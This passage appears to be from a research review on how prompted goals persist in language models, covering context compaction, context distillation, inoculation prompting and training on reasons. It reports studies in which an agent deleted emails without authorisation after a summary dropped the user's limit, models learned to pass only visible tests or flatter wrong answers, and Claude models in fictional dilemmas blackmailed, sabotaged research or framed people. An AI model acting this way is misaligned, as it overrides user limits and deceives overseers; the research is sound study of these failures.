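An implicit weight update lasts only as long as its context, and the model's actual weights stay the same. A goal set in a prompt can therefore affect later work only if a person or program saves some text and puts it into the new context, or if a developer changes the weights through training.

### How saved text carries a goal forward

An agent may keep a memory file on disk and reread it in later sessions, or leave handover notes for another agent. Saved text most often comes from context compaction. When an agent's history approaches the maximum length, the program running the agent has a model summarise it, deletes the original and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information omitted from a summary can't reach the model in later steps. Saved text affects the model through in-context learning,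 like any other prompt.

In *RECAP* (2026), for example, the program pauses the task and tells the model to write a summary for another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints, useful data and next steps. The new context contains the original task prompt, the summary, and the agent's last action with its result. Other programs don't keep the task prompt. In OpenCode, a popular program for coding agents, the new context contains only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so a rule in the user's first message stays in the context only if the summary repeats it.

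With most of the agent's past actions gone, its behaviour depends heavily on how the summary describes the task.

### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the history was compacted into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

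When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one example, the summary had dropped the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating a rule may not be enough when the summary also misdescribes the task.

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 instructions of this kind into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, 17% survived summarising. In the tool-use records, about 90% survived in histories of 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did as histories grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so more material had to fit into the same space. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) likewise found that input length had almost no effect on summary length.

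The chat records probably exaggerate the problem. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an early instruction as part of a finished chat. But in 126 cases where the constraint came from a real programming task and the history concerned only that task, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found smaller losses with stronger models. In one test, the agent had to rebuild an existing program and was forbidden to copy it, use the internet or base its code on the original. The first summary omitted about one of these three rules on average, and after ten summaries about two were missing. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived ten rounds. About a third survived, so later summaries seem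 much less likely than the first to drop a rule. These figures come from only two programming tasks.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction had no measurable effect on task scores. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' files, which remain on disk and show what the agent is building and how far it has got. Instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, exist only in the context. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped these instructions about six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can therefore keep pursuing its goal without the limits it was given, and a benchmark that scores only the finished product won't detect this.

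Saving the whole history in a file for the agent to consult did not improve scores either. An agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to search for it. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate program that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to every summary. The program preserved over 90% of the constraints, and models then complied 93% to 96% of the time. Rewording the summarising prompt to emphasise constraints helped much less, preserving under 40% of them in the chat records.

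### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the same model serves as teacher and student but only the teacher sees the prompt:

1. Put the prompt c before a query x and let the teacher write a response y. Repeat this for many queries.
2. Remove the prompt.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token of the responses.

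The training minimises the average, over queries and responses, of

Σₜ KL( P(next token | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(next token | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

P is the teacher's distribution and Q is the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

Suppose a prompt asks for curt replies. The teacher, which sees the prompt, starts a reply with "No" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. The student, which doesn't see the prompt, starts with each word 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

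*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) cites work on the method from as early as 2021, when Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used it to train the effect of a long prompt of helpful conversations into a model. Snell and colleagues extended it in 2022 to other uses, including instructions and step-by-step reasoning. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a newer version in which the student writes the responses itself, without the prompt, and training minimises KL(Q ‖ P) instead (about 0.22 in the example). This corrects the student on text it tends to produce, including its own mistakes.

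In the log-odds equation for personas, distillation moves evidence from the prompt into the prior. A distilled persona is present from the start of every conversation and can't be lost when the conversation is summarized. But contrary examples can still outweigh the prior. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, safety training also changed the starting point, and enough demonstrations overcame the training.

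How much of a prompt's effect transfers depends on the queries used in training. A single query conveys only what the prompt implies for that query, so *Doc-to-LoRA* recommends using many. If a developer distils a curt persona using only billing questions, the objective doesn't determine whether the student will also write a curt birthday poem.

Distillation can also make a model worse at using the original prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the prompt back after distillation can make the student get questions wrong that it answers correctly without it. One possible reason is that the prompt's effect is counted twice. If the prompt adds 4 to the log odds of a behaviour and training builds the same 4 into the weights, using both could add 8, and the model would overdo the behaviour.

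Each new prompt also needs its own training run, which is too slow for interactive use. *Encode Once, Answer Many* and *Doc-to-LoRA* both try to avoid this by training a system once to convert any new text into a form the model can use without rereading the text.

### Inoculation prompting

Context distillation removes a prompt before training, so that the weights must produce its effect. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that training needs to change the weights less. The developer leaves this prompt out in ordinary use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in parallel, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

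Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits and applied them to unrelated requests. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

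In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the inoculation prompt to only the Spanish half made the model answer reliably in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. For a token with probability p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. If a prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1, so training changes the weights less to make that token likely.

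Wichers and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the more strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour before training, the better it should suppress that behaviour afterwards. Their training data taught both a useful skill and a fault. The table gives the correlation between how strongly each prompt brought out the fault in the original model and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Model | Skill | Fault | Correlation |
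|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Writing code | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B | Solving maths problems | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Favouring reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Harassing the reader | 0.69 |

A fifth case fits less well, because inoculation worked on Qwen 2 even though none of the prompts made it cheat on coding tests before training. Even when all the training answers were cheats, two of the four prompts left the model better at the coding problems than before training. Perhaps the prompts made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear, or the model learned the connection between the instruction and the cheating during training. One of the most effective prompts for this model was an example of cheating code rather than an instruction.

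Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the maths model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user explicitly asked them to.

### What a training example implies

Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, found that models trained to slip insecure code into ordinary programming answers became broadly misaligned. As a control, they trained other models on insecure code that the user had requested for a benign reason, such as a class on computer security, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. If training only strengthened the demonstrated outputs, similar code should have had a similar effect in both cases.

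The difference makes sense if training responds to what an example implies about the assistant, as in the persona selection model. Suppose a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to put a security flaw in ordinary code. Each example multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user has asked for flawed code to show students, either assistant would supply it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the example is almost no evidence of malice.

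Tan and colleagues argue that the benign reason acted as an inoculation. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another cheating on tasks, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the prompt substantially reduced broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow habit. The result for odd tastes is the most surprising, because those answers were harmless.

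A meaningless string of symbols, used as the training prompt, did not prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. Neither did a placebo that closely resembled a successful prompt but did not mention the flaws in the code. These results count against the simpler explanation that the model learns to misbehave only when the training prompt is present, because any distinctive prompt should then have worked.

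Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning more directly by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, so an association taught this way doesn't always inoculate strongly.

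Some conditional learning probably occurs. Various system prompts, including one that only described the security of the model's code, could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. Models trained with Betley and colleagues' benign reason behaved similarly. Inoculation therefore changes when a model shows a trait more than whether it can.

### Training on reasons

If training depends on what examples imply, examples that explain a decision should teach more than examples that only show it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

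They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. For a second dataset, they produced better responses by adding instructions about values, such as honesty and respect for human decisions, to the system prompt. They removed these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice in the second. In a third dataset, the users, not the assistant, faced the ethical dilemmas. They asked for advice, and the assistant explained what it thought they should do.

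| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples most like the test had the least effect when they showed only the right action. The advice dataset matched the result of the larger set of dilemmas with about 1/28 of the text, and produced better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

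Reasons may not explain all of this, because the datasets differed in other ways. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the reasoning, the advice or the consistency of the character, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Kutasov and colleagues report a result that mirrors inoculation. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour further when a system prompt about ruthlessly pursuing goals came before them. A model is less likely to behave well after such a prompt, so training on good behaviour there changes its weights more.

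Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate test with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, is less optimistic. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training data generalises better than other data on a limited set of tests. They had also seen narrow generalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the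 tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Part of the difficulty may be that the model attaches what it learns to a particular character. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the difference was still there in Opus 4.5.
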